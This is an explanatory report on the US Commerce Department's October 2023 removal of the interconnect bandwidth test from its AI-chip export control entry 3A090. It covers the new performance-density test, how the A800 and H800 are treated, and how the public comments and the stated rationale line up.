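# Why the US Commerce Department dropped the interconnect bandwidth test for AI chips in October 2023

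## The 2022 chip test and what replaced it

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of the chips companies use to train advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, identified these chips with a test that combined two measurements: how much arithmetic a chip performs each second, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A year later BIS removed the data-exchange measurement and added computing power per unit of chip area. It said the change was meant to prevent technical workarounds.

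Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items, defines the restricted AI chips. The "3" stands for electronics and the "A" for equipment and components. Exporters need a licence to send a listed item to the destinations its entry names. Under the 2022 rules, BIS reviewed most applications to send 3A090 chips to China with a presumption of denial, so a chip that barely met the definition was almost impossible to sell there, while one that narrowly missed it could usually be exported without a licence. A companion entry, 4A090, applied the same rules to computers and circuit boards containing such chips. BIS also claimed authority over chips made abroad with certain American technology or software, which matters because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading AI chips.

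*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022; "the 2022 rule") created the chip entry, 3A090. BIS released it on 7 October 2022 as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The chip entry took effect on 21 October, and comments were due by 12 December, a deadline BIS later extended. BIS asked from the outset whether "a broader or different scope of control" would suit these chips better. It answered on 17 October 2023 with a second interim final rule (BIS, 2023; "the 2023 rule"), which took effect on 17 November and was open for comment until 18 December.

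### Why links between chips matter

A speed limit on data exchange makes sense as a test for AI chips because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, and often none can hold one. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills 200 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. The A100, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the 2022 controls, has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's datasheet. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, each of which passes its results to the next. They also run several copies of the model on different batches of training data, and the copies must regularly pool their corrections. Both methods require chips to exchange large amounts of data throughout training, and a chip waiting for data does no useful arithmetic.

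Nvidia (2020) wrote in a datasheet for its HGX A100 servers that spreading applications over several processors "requires extremely fast movement of data". Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it sells the fast links, but BIS took much the same view. In the 2023 rule, it invited proposals for products in which a group of, for example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely among themselves but could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) with anything outside the group, in at least one direction. BIS thought that such a design could hinder the training of the largest models while still permitting training at small or medium scale. The practical effect of a milder cut in link speed is harder to determine.

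### The 2022 test

Under the 2022 rule, BIS controlled a chip only if it had an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of 600 GB/s or more and also scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing power.

The transfer rate is the chip's interconnect bandwidth. "Aggregate" and "bidirectional" mean that the exporter adds up every connection and counts traffic in both directions. BIS left out traffic to and from volatile memory, the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. With memory included, the 600 GB/s limit would have done little to distinguish between chips, since the original A100 reads its own memory at 1,555 GB/s. BIS also counted chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate, so a manufacturer could not get under the limit with a software setting that the customer might later undo.

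BIS measured computing power in "bits x TOPS", which is the length in bits of the numbers a chip operates on, multiplied by its trillions of operations per second. It multiplied by length because chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so a raw count of operations would depend on which format the manufacturer chose to advertise. *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture In-Depth* (Nvidia, 2020) lists the A100's dense matrix rates as 1,248 trillion operations per second on 4-bit integers, 624 trillion on 8-bit integers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, all of which give a product of 4,992. BIS's own examples of a chip exactly at the threshold were one that performs 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits.

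A chip could reach 4,800 in four ways. Its ordinary digital processors, which execute machine instructions, could reach it on their own. So could its "primitive computational units", BIS's term for a broad class that included artificial neurons, multiply-accumulate circuits and several experimental devices. The third way was through analogue units, which have no bit length in the usual sense, so BIS multiplied their operations by a fixed 8. A chip that mixed these kinds of unit could also reach 4,800 on their combined total. None of these routes counted unless the chip also reached 600 GB/s.

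A very powerful chip with links of 599 GB/s was therefore outside 3A090. It fell into a lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, which covered chips with at least 8 TOPS or 150 GB/s. BIS controlled that entry for anti-terrorism reasons. Those controls required licences for countries such as Iran and North Korea, but they alone did not require a licence for China. Restrictions on particular buyers and uses still applied. The same rule limited supplies for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on a US blacklist, the Entity List.

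When BIS introduced the new chip entry, it explained at length why it wanted to restrict advanced computing, but not why it set the limit at 600.

### The 2023 test

The 2023 rule replaced bits x TOPS with total processing performance (TPP) and added performance density. BIS defined them as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

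MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the step that neural networks repeat most. The factor of 2 in TPP follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately on datasheets. TPP is therefore on the same scale as the old measure, and BIS kept the old threshold of 4,800 and the same two examples of chips that just reach it.

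The counting rules did become tighter. In 2022 BIS took the bit length from the longest input or output of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and accumulate the result in 32 bits. Read literally, the 2022 wording would double the score for such a calculation, although BIS's own example of 300 trillion operations at 16 bits implies the lower figure. The 2023 definition uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication. Exporters still use the highest performance the manufacturer claims in its published material, and still use the figure for dense matrices, ignoring the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

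A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. Applicable die area includes only logic dies, which do the computing, so the memory stacks beside the processor in an AI chip don't count. Logic dies count only if they have non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon and are used in modern advanced manufacturing. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower a chip's density score by adding a large die made with older, flat transistors.

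With these two quantities BIS divided 3A090 into an upper and a lower tier:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The 2022 test controlled a chip only if it met both conditions, whereas a chip now falls in the upper tier if it meets either of two. The first is a TPP of at least 4,800, regardless of the chip's size or interconnect speed. The second is a density of at least 5.92 with a TPP of at least 1,600. The new 3A090 does not include interconnect bandwidth, but BIS kept the 150 GB/s criterion in 3A991.p.

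Under the density test, a chip with a larger die can face lighter controls. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 falls in the upper tier if its applicable die area is about 270 mm² or less, which gives it a density of at least 5.92. With a larger area, up to 500 mm², it falls in the lower tier, and above 500 mm² it falls outside 3A090 altogether. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 mm² to fall outside the entry. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are outside it at any size.

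BIS then made allowances for chips sold for other purposes, such as consumer graphics. 3A090 does not apply to a chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. BIS also created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which lets exporters ship lower-tier data-centre chips, and chips not intended for data centres with a TPP of 4,800 or more, without a licence. Upper-tier data-centre chips are not eligible. Two chips with identical scores can therefore face different rules if their makers designed or advertised them for different markets.

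To use the exception for shipments to China, an exporter must notify BIS before the first shipment under a purchase order and wait 25 calendar days while BIS and other agencies review the notice. On the twenty-fifth day, the exporter receives either a confirmation number or notice that it cannot use the exception. The same procedure applies to Macau and to the other destinations in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes. The exception does not cover military users or uses in any country. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

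In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the 3A090 licence requirement beyond China and Macau to some other countries in three of its country groups, because it feared that buyers would divert chips through them. Unlike for China, it adopted a presumption of approval for most of these destinations, except where the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another D:5 destination.

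### The A100, A800 and H800 under both tests

BIS relies on the performance that manufacturers claim, so anyone with the datasheets can run the tests. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. It also advertises 624 trillion for sparse matrices, but BIS disregards that figure. Each A100 has 12 of Nvidia's NVLink links, which each carry 25 GB/s in each direction, for a total of 600 GB/s. The datasheet also lists 64 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the rest of a server, bringing total input and output bandwidth to 664 GB/s. With that bandwidth and a compute score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, the A100 met both conditions of the 2022 test.

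The A100 also falls under 3A090 as BIS rewrote it. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the chip's 312 trillion operations are 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16, again 4,992, which is enough on its own to put the chip in 3A090.a. The chip also qualifies through its performance density. TSMC makes the 826 mm² die on a 7-nanometre process with non-planar transistors, so the whole die area counts, and the density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. A chip with half the A100's computing power and half its die area would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density, so it would still fall under 3A090.a.

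The A100 only just meets each of these thresholds. Its score of 4,992 is 4 per cent above the compute threshold, its density is 2 per cent above 5.92, and its total NVLink bandwidth is exactly 600 GB/s. BIS most likely used the A100 as its reference point and set the thresholds at or just below the chip's figures.

The A800 is the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a server maker's product guide, lists the data-centre model with the same 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second as the A100, but an NVLink rate of 400 GB/s, which is a third lower. Nvidia's own datasheet for a workstation card with the A800 name also gives 400 GB/s, and lists as many processing cores as the A100 has. Adding 64 GB/s for PCIe brings the total to only 464 GB/s, so the A800 fell outside 3A090 under the 2022 test, even though its compute score of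 4,992 was the same as that of the A100, which BIS had restricted.

Under the 2023 test, the data-centre A800 belongs in 3A090.a with the A100 because its TPP of 4,992 is above the 4,800 threshold. The speed of its links and the size of its die do not affect this. Exporters cannot use the notification exception for it, so they need a licence to send it to China.

Nvidia likewise made the H800 as a version of the H100, the A100's faster successor, with interconnect bandwidth cut below 600 GB/s. That cut kept it out of 3A090 under the 2022 test, regardless of its computing power. From November 2023 only TPP and density count. The 3A090.a.1 threshold, a TPP of 4,800, corresponds to 300 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. The A100 had already passed that level in 2020, so the H800 could have escaped 3A090.a.1 only if Nvidia had made it slower at arithmetic than the A100.

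## The reasons the Commerce Department published

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the most direct official explanation for dropping the interconnect condition in one sentence of a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), published with the 2023 rule on 17 October. BIS based the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" on public comments, recent technological developments, and analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. It did not say which comments or developments it meant, or what its analysis found.

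In the preamble to the 2023 rule, which explains the rule and answers comments, BIS explained why it wanted to control more chips but gave no argument for dropping the interconnect bandwidth test. Readers have to infer one from BIS's wider reasoning.

### Why BIS wanted to control more chips

BIS was worried about chips mainly because of the AI models they train. In the preamble, it wrote that large dual-use models, which have both civilian and military applications, could help China design weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and could make military planning and logistics quicker and more accurate. It listed battlefield uses including automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. As evidence of China's intentions, it cited the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment of February 2023, which noted China's goal of surpassing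 the military capability of the United States and its allies.

BIS did not think that restricting sales to known military buyers would be enough. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, and BIS told one commenter that this policy had made it much harder to tell which sales would serve only civilian purposes. If BIS cannot reliably identify military buyers, it has to rely more on restricting the chips themselves, and leaving a useful chip out of the definition becomes a serious weakness.

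By October 2023, BIS had concluded that some chips below its 2022 parameters were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and it thought it necessary to control them. It had continued to study the controls after they took effect, drawing on open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, and had learned that certain additional chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had restricted.

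These statements make a strong case against the interconnect condition, although BIS never applied them to it. An export control on AI chips is meant to keep a capability from the buyer. If two chips train a model about equally well and the rule restricts only one, the buyer can order the other and lose little. If BIS was right about training capability, the A100 and the A800, a version with slower interconnect, were such a pair. An exporter could comply with the 2022 rule and still supply nearly everything BIS had meant to withhold. Both chips exceeded the rule's existing compute threshold, so BIS could close this gap by deleting the interconnect condition.

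The claim of "nearly comparable" performance is the weak point, because BIS published nothing that would let an outsider check it. The preamble names neither the A800 nor the H800, and it gives no training times, model sizes or costs for any chip. Some of the evidence came from the intelligence community, so BIS may have been unable to publish it. "Nearly" also allows for a real difference in performance, and BIS did not say how large a difference it found.

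Even if BIS was right, its argument shows only that the 600 GB/s limit was too high. BIS could have covered the A800 by setting the limit below that chip's total of 464 GB/s. The preamble doesn't explain why BIS removed the limit entirely.

BIS also cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and had used such chips in data centres outside China. In response, it extended the licence requirement to more countries and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China. The reports were about who was obtaining restricted chips, so they could justify wider geographical controls but not a change in the technical test for which chips are restricted.

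### The missing explanation

BIS wrote little in the preamble about the links between chips. The word "interconnect" appears only in an exchange where a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered to the definition of a supercomputer. BIS replied that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores working in parallel in one location, joined by a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. "Transfer rate", the 2022 rule's term for interconnect bandwidth, appears only where a commenter asked BIS to define it and BIS wrongly replied that it was keeping the measure.

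BIS removed the interconnect bandwidth condition without naming it. In section C.1 of the preamble, which covers the changes to 3A090, BIS wrote that it was deleting "paragraph a, including paragraphs a.1 through a.4" and replacing it with simplified paragraphs. The four sub-paragraphs contained the four ways of reaching the 2022 compute threshold. The 600 GB/s limit was in the opening words of paragraph a, so it was deleted too. Elsewhere in section C, BIS summarised its response to "technical workarounds" as adding a density parameter and restructuring the control, without mentioning that it was also removing a parameter.

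BIS's use of the word "simplified" suggests that it may also have wanted a simpler test. Commenters had complained that the calculations in 3A090 were unclear, and BIS replied that it had rewritten the entry to make them simpler, which it considered better than compiling a practitioner's guide. Dropping the interconnect condition does simplify the test, since exporters no longer have to add up the speed of every input and output to classify a chip under 3A090. But simplicity was more likely a side benefit than the reason, because BIS's replies were about the computing-power score and its press release did not list simplicity among its grounds.

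Only one of the three grounds in the press release, the national security analysis, has a clear counterpart in the preamble. BIS counted 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics, six of them under the heading for 3A090. None of the six, as BIS summarised them, was a request to remove the transfer rate. A commenter may have made that request and been left out of the summary, but BIS did not identify the comments it was relying on.

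BIS was even less clear about which recent technological developments it meant. It wrote in the preamble that controls with specified parameters may need re-evaluation over time, which is true of any technical threshold. It may have meant the chips Nvidia had developed to comply with the 2022 rule, or new ways of combining several chips, but it did not say so.

BIS may have explained its reasons more fully in private. It wrote that it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees to revise the parameters of 3A090, and that it tries to share the background and policy goals of its controls with these committees, particularly in closed sessions. It issued the 2023 rule without first publishing a proposed version, under an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it never had to defend the removal publicly beforehand.

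BIS still considered the speed of data exchange relevant to training when it dropped the test, since in the same document it asked for proposals for groups of chips with a 1 GB/s cap on outside communication. It suggested enforcing the cap by having each device identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, with the secret keys held in tamperproof hardware inside the device. BIS wanted the proposals to be difficult to circumvent and to include estimates of their cost and of the demand for such products.

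In 2023, BIS therefore stopped using bandwidth to decide whether a chip belonged in 3A090, but it remained interested in using a much tighter bandwidth limit to exempt chips that would otherwise be restricted.

### The contradictory answer to Topic 21

In Topic 21 of the preamble, BIS answered a request to define the transfer rate. The commenter wanted either a technical note in 3A090 or a formal definition elsewhere in the regulations, with an explanation of how to calculate the rate over all inputs and outputs. Under the 2022 rule, a small difference in counting could decide whether a chip near 600 GB/s needed a licence.

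BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is an entry's classification number). It added that it had made the criterion clearer by replacing the entry's five technical notes with four new ones. It did not give the simplest answer, that exporters no longer needed the calculation for 3A090.

The answer to Topic 21 conflicts with the new text of 3A090. Neither of the two paragraphs in 3A090 contains a transfer-rate condition, and none of the four technical notes explains how to calculate a transfer rate. BIS also announced the removal in a press release on the same day. Exporters have to follow the binding text, so the answer to Topic 21 did not keep the condition in force.

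BIS's answer to Topic 21 most likely survived from an earlier draft. The document contains other signs of late editing. BIS refers to a subsection F in section C.1, although the subsections stop at E, and to a Note 4 to 3A090 in the binding text, although the entry has only three notes. If BIS wrote the answer when the draft still contained a transfer-rate test, it may have decided late to drop the test, which would also help explain why the preamble contains no argument for doing so.

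This is an inference from drafting errors, which have at least one other possible explanation. BIS kept a transfer-rate criterion of 150 GB/s in 3A991.p, the lower-tier entry, and whoever wrote the answer may have confused that entry with 3A090. BIS corrected the rule in April 2024 but did not restore a transfer-rate test to 3A090.

### The press call, and which change caught the A800

On 16 October, the day before BIS released the rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other officials held a call with reporters. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, a trade news report, quotes Raimondo and other officials, whom it does not name. A senior official said the updates focused on closing loopholes, addressing new "technical developments" in semiconductors and monitoring how the 2022 rule was working.

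Raimondo said the updates were "specifically designed to control access to computing power" and would significantly slow China's development of next-generation frontier AI. This is the closest any of the officials' quoted remarks comes to explaining why the department dropped the interconnect condition. If the aim is to control computing power, a chip with all of the A100's computing power should not be exempt just because it exchanges data more slowly. She did not make that argument herself, at least in the remarks the report quotes.

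Another official said that Nvidia's "A880 and H800 would be restricted" under the new parameters. The first chip is actually called the A800, so either the official misspoke or the outlet misprinted the name.

Export Compliance Daily, citing administration officials, credited the new density threshold with capturing both the A800 and the H800. This conflates the new threshold with another change BIS made at the same time, the removal of the interconnect condition. Removing that condition was enough to restrict the A800, because the chip already exceeded the compute threshold that BIS carried over from 2022. It was also enough to restrict the H800, unless Nvidia had made that chip slower at arithmetic than the A100.

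The density test is for chips with less computing power. The chip in the earlier example has half the A100's computing power and half its die area, so its TPP is too low for the compute threshold, but its density is as high as the A100's. Assuming this chip is sold for data centres and has links as slow as the A800's, the table gives the outcome for it and for the A800 under the two real tests and two that BIS could have written instead.

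| Version of the test | A800 | Half-size chip |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 test | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| The 2022 test without the 600 GB/s condition | Restricted | Outside 3A090 |
| The 2022 test with density as an alternative to compute, but 600 GB/s still required | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| The 2023 test | Restricted | Restricted |

Removing the interconnect condition is enough to restrict the A800, but restricting the half-size chip also requires the density test. If the department had added the density test but still restricted only chips with at least 600 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, the rule would have covered neither chip.

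Density would have been decisive for the A800 under one alternative design, in which BIS kept the 2022 test unchanged and added a separate density test with no interconnect condition. If the A800 uses the same die as the A100, it has the same density and would have narrowly met the density test's threshold for restriction. But the rule BIS adopted restricts the A800 whatever its density.

BIS's own descriptions suggest that the two thresholds had different purposes. In the press release, BIS called the compute threshold "preexisting" and said it had designed the density threshold to "preempt future workarounds". Nvidia had already developed the A800 and H800, so they were not future workarounds. In the preamble, BIS described the workaround as "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", which could match restricted chips when combined. The A800 has as much computing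 power as the restricted A100, so a buyer would not need a larger number of A800s to match it.

An official on the press call gave much the same purpose for the density test, saying it was there to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer strings chips together in larger quantities to achieve similar performance. Strictly, a chiplet is a small die that a manufacturer packages with others to work as one chip, whereas BIS wrote in the preamble about buying many separate chips. Both explanations are about combining less powerful parts, not about a full-strength chip whose maker has slowed its links.

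### Keeping consumer chips out

Removing the interconnect condition also created a problem for BIS, because a gaming graphics card with a TPP of 4,800 or more would fall under 3A090, the same entry as a data-centre chip. Gaming cards can do arithmetic very quickly, but they usually work alone and have little need for fast links to other cards, so the 2022 test had left most of them out without BIS having to mention them.

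Raimondo told reporters on the call that the government did not want to be "more restrictive than necessary", according to Export Compliance Daily. To avoid this, BIS made allowances for chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Its press release described them as an exemption for consumer applications and a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips". BIS did not say it made these allowances because it had dropped the interconnect condition, but they partly replace that condition by limiting which chips face the full restrictions.

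The replacement test is less exact. An exporter could apply the old test by adding up the speeds on a datasheet, but deciding whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres takes some judgement. BIS evidently saw this difficulty, because it asked for comments on how to define such chips more specifically.

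## What the public comments said about the chip test

BIS's press release gave public comments as one reason for removing the interconnect condition, but the comments BIS summarised in the preamble only weakly support that claim. Those about the chip test mostly asked how to calculate a chip's score. None asked BIS to restrict chips with slower links, as removing the condition did.

### How BIS collected the comments

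Companies began asking questions as soon as BIS released the 2022 rule. BIS had received more than 100 by 13 October 2022, according to *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), the text of a public briefing by the head of export administration at BIS. One questioner wanted a technical contact who could explain terms the rule had left undefined. Kendler advised submitting such questions as comments, which helps explain why many of the comments were requests for guidance.

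In a notice published on 7 December, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended the comment deadline to 31 January 2023 so that commenters would have more time to study the rule and benefit from the bureau's public outreach.

The Federal Register's online record of the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule shows 49 comments by late February 2023. BIS counted 43 comments as "responsive" and summarised them without naming the commenters. It did not explain the difference, but some of the other six may have been duplicates or off the subject. BIS later reused the same docket, BIS-2022-0025, for comments on the 2023 rule. Those include the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), which cannot have influenced the October 2023 decision because it came later.

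### What commenters found unclear

The comments on 3A090 are in Topics 19 to 24. The most basic complaint was about the unit of computing power, TOPS (trillions of operations per second). In Topic 24, a commenter objected that the rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry has no consistent definition. A commenter in Topic 23 found the calculations unclear and asked for a formula. BIS agreed with both. It also acknowledged comments that exporters could calculate TOPS in several ways and that the 2022 technical notes were not good enough to produce consistent answers.

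In Topic 20, a commenter worried that the 2022 rule counted too many kinds of operations. One of its technical notes included "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations", such as shifting or comparing individual bits, which almost any chip that handles data performs. The commenter asked whether BIS meant to include every kind of data processing, and how exporters should classify a component for a router or switch, the devices that direct traffic through a network. The interconnect condition would have exempted few such components, since they are built to move large amounts of data. BIS answered that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router or switch as a computer. BIS did not address bit manipulation in its reply, but the 2023 definition excludes it by counting only multiply-accumulate operations.

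Topic 22 concerned programmable chips, whose function the customer sets after buying them. One customer might configure a field-programmable gate array as a signal processor, for example, and another might configure it as a network controller. The commenter said that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate or communicate. Their scores depend on which configuration the exporter assumes, and the 2022 wording covered chips "programmable to have" the 600 GB/s rate, so exporters had to consider what a customer might do later. The commenter asked BIS to provide a practical manual or to borrow measures from its existing entries for programmable devices. BIS chose to simplify the calculation instead.

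Only Topic 21, the request to define the transfer rate, was specifically about interconnect bandwidth. It is hard to know which connections to count. Suppose a chip has 11 links to other AI chips, each carrying 25 GB/s in each direction, and a PCIe connection to the server's main processor that carries 64 GB/s in both directions combined. The links alone total 550 GB/s, which is below the limit, but adding PCIe brings the total to 614 GB/s, which is above it. The words "all inputs and outputs" suggest that PCIe counts, but an exporter who thought of interconnect as the links between AI chips might have left it out.

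BIS wrongly replied that it was keeping the parameter. A clear definition of the parameter would have helped with borderline chips, but it would not have covered the A800, which was well below the bandwidth limit even when its PCIe bandwidth was counted.

Topic 19 was about overlap with 4A003, an older entry for computers. That entry sets a limit on adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. The commenter noted that the limit was 29, soon to rise to 70, and that BIS had not explained whether the old limit or the new one applied to licence applications for China. BIS replied that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, while the older formula describes the combined performance of several. It accepted that a computer could exceed both limits, and added a paragraph to 4A003 for such computers.

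The US-China Business Council, which represents nearly 280 American companies that do business with China, made a broader version of this complaint in *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It listed several older entries that might overlap with the new ones and asked BIS which took precedence. BIS responded to such complaints by adding a separate paragraph to each of nine older entries to show exporters which products the new controls affected.

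BIS described 3A090 as a test of a single chip. That is accurate for computing power, but the interconnect condition was the only part of the 2022 entry that measured how well a chip could work with others. In BIS's summary, no commenter discussed whether 600 GB/s was a sensible threshold.

### How two engineers could score one chip differently

The complaint about undefined operations mattered because the definition could decide whether a chip needed a licence. Suppose a chip performs 120 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping the running total in 32 bits. One engineer follows the datasheet convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which gives 240 trillion operations per second, and uses 16 as the bit length. Her score is 240 × 16 = 3,840, below the threshold of 4,800.

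Her colleague reads the 2022 rule literally and uses the 32-bit output, so his score is 240 × 32 = 7,680. If the chip's links reach 600 GB/s, he will conclude that it needs a licence for China, while she will conclude that 3A090 doesn't cover it.

They could also disagree about the number of operations. An engineer who regards a multiply-accumulate as a single step would count 120 trillion, which halves both scores:

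| Operations counted per multiply-accumulate | Score at 16 bits | Score at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,920 | 3,840 |
| Two | 3,840 | 7,680 |

The highest score is four times the lowest. The rule required relying on the manufacturer's claims, which helps when a brochure gives the number of operations per second, but doesn't help the manufacturer's own engineers decide what to claim or settle which bit length to use. The 2023 definition of total processing performance (TPP) allows only one result, 2 × 120 × 16 = 3,840.

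Under the 2022 test, exporters of chips with slow links could skip the TOPS calculation. Once BIS removed the interconnect condition, they could not, so an ambiguity of this size would have affected far more products. The comments about TOPS therefore helped BIS fix a measure it was about to rely on more heavily, even though the commenters, as BIS summarised them, had not asked it to rely on that measure more.

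### The role of the advisory committees

BIS consults industry through standing panels called technical advisory committees. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC) was the one most involved in rewriting 3A090. BIS wrote that it worked closely with ISTAC on the technical note that defines TPP, and consulted it before deciding against a practitioner's guide. BIS also credited its committees with helping to revise the parameters of 3A090. Interconnect bandwidth was one of those parameters, so the committees may well have discussed removing it.

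BIS had also consulted the committees before issuing the 2022 rule, but perhaps only briefly. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), a trade body whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US industry by revenue, commented on 13 January 2023 that it understood this consultation to have taken place under a "highly irregular and compressed timeframe". It thought the haste had made the advice less useful, and that rules of this kind raised questions too complex for the committees to handle. It wanted BIS to publish major rules in draft first. In the preamble, BIS replied to such comments that national security had required it to act quickly.

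The association also asked BIS to explain to the committees why its electronics and computer controls exist. It argued that nobody could infer the reason for a threshold from reading the entry, and suggested that BIS share its justification documents, or redacted summaries, with a small group of committee members. The unexplained 600 GB/s limit illustrates the problem, because commenters who did not know its purpose could not easily show that it was failing.

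The remarks BIS published from an open ISTAC session on 2 November 2022 do not mention the interconnect condition. In them, Kendler (2022) urged members to submit written comments and answered some of the questions they had sent her. Those questions were about chip factories, supercomputers, checks on buyers and possible future controls. She did not discuss how to calculate a chip's score or where BIS should set the limits in 3A090.

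### Whether anyone asked for the change

None of the 78 topics contains a request to drop or lower the interconnect condition, and none mentions the A800. This is more telling because BIS did summarise comments about other ways around the rule, and one about chipmakers slowing their links to escape the test would have fitted easily among them. One commenter warned that Chinese users could rent computing power abroad through cloud services. Another thought that a Chinese computer centre might quietly add equipment until it passed the supercomputer threshold. Another comment concerned Americans giving up their citizenship to help China build advanced chips, which the commenter considered "a very clear loophole".

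The commenter who came closest to such a warning, in Topic 12, expected China to face growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI and thought it might explore every viable path. BIS acknowledged this general prediction, but its summary of the comment contains no proposal for changing 3A090.

The Semiconductor Industry Association did not mention interconnect bandwidth or the A800 in its 17-page letter. Its main question about the chip thresholds was whether they would stay fixed, because it feared that fixed thresholds would cover more and more laptops, phones and cars as technology improved. It pointed out that the government had eventually lifted strict controls on consumer encryption and satellite-navigation software because those products had become impossible to control. Despite this concern, BIS kept the compute threshold and widened the entry.

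The US-China Business Council did not raise the interconnect condition either, and said that it supported "narrow, clearly defined licensing parameters". Business groups had little reason to ask BIS to remove the condition, since that would have meant asking for fewer sales to China. Think tanks, academics or private citizens who supported the controls were more likely to ask for its removal. BIS summarised several supportive comments, but none on this point. The only member of Congress in the summary passed on a constituent's concern that the rule was too broad.

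BIS's summary of the comments is incomplete. It follows the association's wording closely enough that several of its points are recognisable. Topic 1, for example, includes the association's complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, which BIS answered by citing the simpler calculations in the new 3A090. But the association also asked what would persuade BIS to license a 3A090 chip for China despite the presumption of denial, and whether proof of a purely civilian use, such as healthcare or gaming, would be enough. None of the 78 topics includes that question. If BIS could leave out a question about 3A090 from the industry's main trade body, it could also have left out a request to drop the interconnect condition. The docket holds more than 40 comments besides these two letters, and any of them might contain such a request.

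The public cannot check some of the other possibilities. BIS let commenters submit confidential business information if they also filed a public version, so a company could have told BIS confidentially about sales or tests of the A800. Committee members could have recommended the change in a closed session. BIS may also have used "public comments" loosely, to include criticism from outside the docket, such as a House committee's letter about the limit.

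BIS also cited public comments among its sources for the finding that additional chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. But none of the comments it summarised compares the training performance of different chips. If a comment did contribute to that finding, BIS probably left that part out of its summary.

The claim about public comments may still be true in a weaker sense. In its answer to Topic 23, BIS wrote that it was adopting "alternative control parameters" to address the commenters' concerns, and Topics 21 and 22 were partly about the difficulty of calculating a chip's transfer rate. But BIS could have addressed that difficulty with a better definition, which the commenter in Topic 21 had requested. It wrote one for computing power, and it could have done the same for the transfer rate without restricting any more chips.

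## Whether to lower the interconnect limit or drop it

The main alternative to removing the interconnect condition was to lower its limit. On 28 July 2023, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi (2023) asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to lower it. They were the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. They wrote that companies in China and elsewhere had found workarounds that gave China legal access to chips that could train AI models efficiently. They wanted the 600 GB/s limit "lowered sufficiently to prevent clever engineering" of this kind.

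They gave no new figure, and "sufficiently" is hard to turn into one. A limit just under the A800's total of 464 GB/s would have restricted that chip but not one with slightly slower links. They also wanted BIS to consider the limit "in tandem with" other relevant parameters, which they didn't name, but they did not ask BIS to remove the condition.

BIS had stopped taking comments on the 2022 rule six months earlier. The two legislators wanted a stricter approach than the one officials were then considering, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2023). Shortly before BIS released the new rule, TechSpot's *Nvidia H800 faces potential China export ban* still mentioned speculation that the government might lower the interconnect limit.

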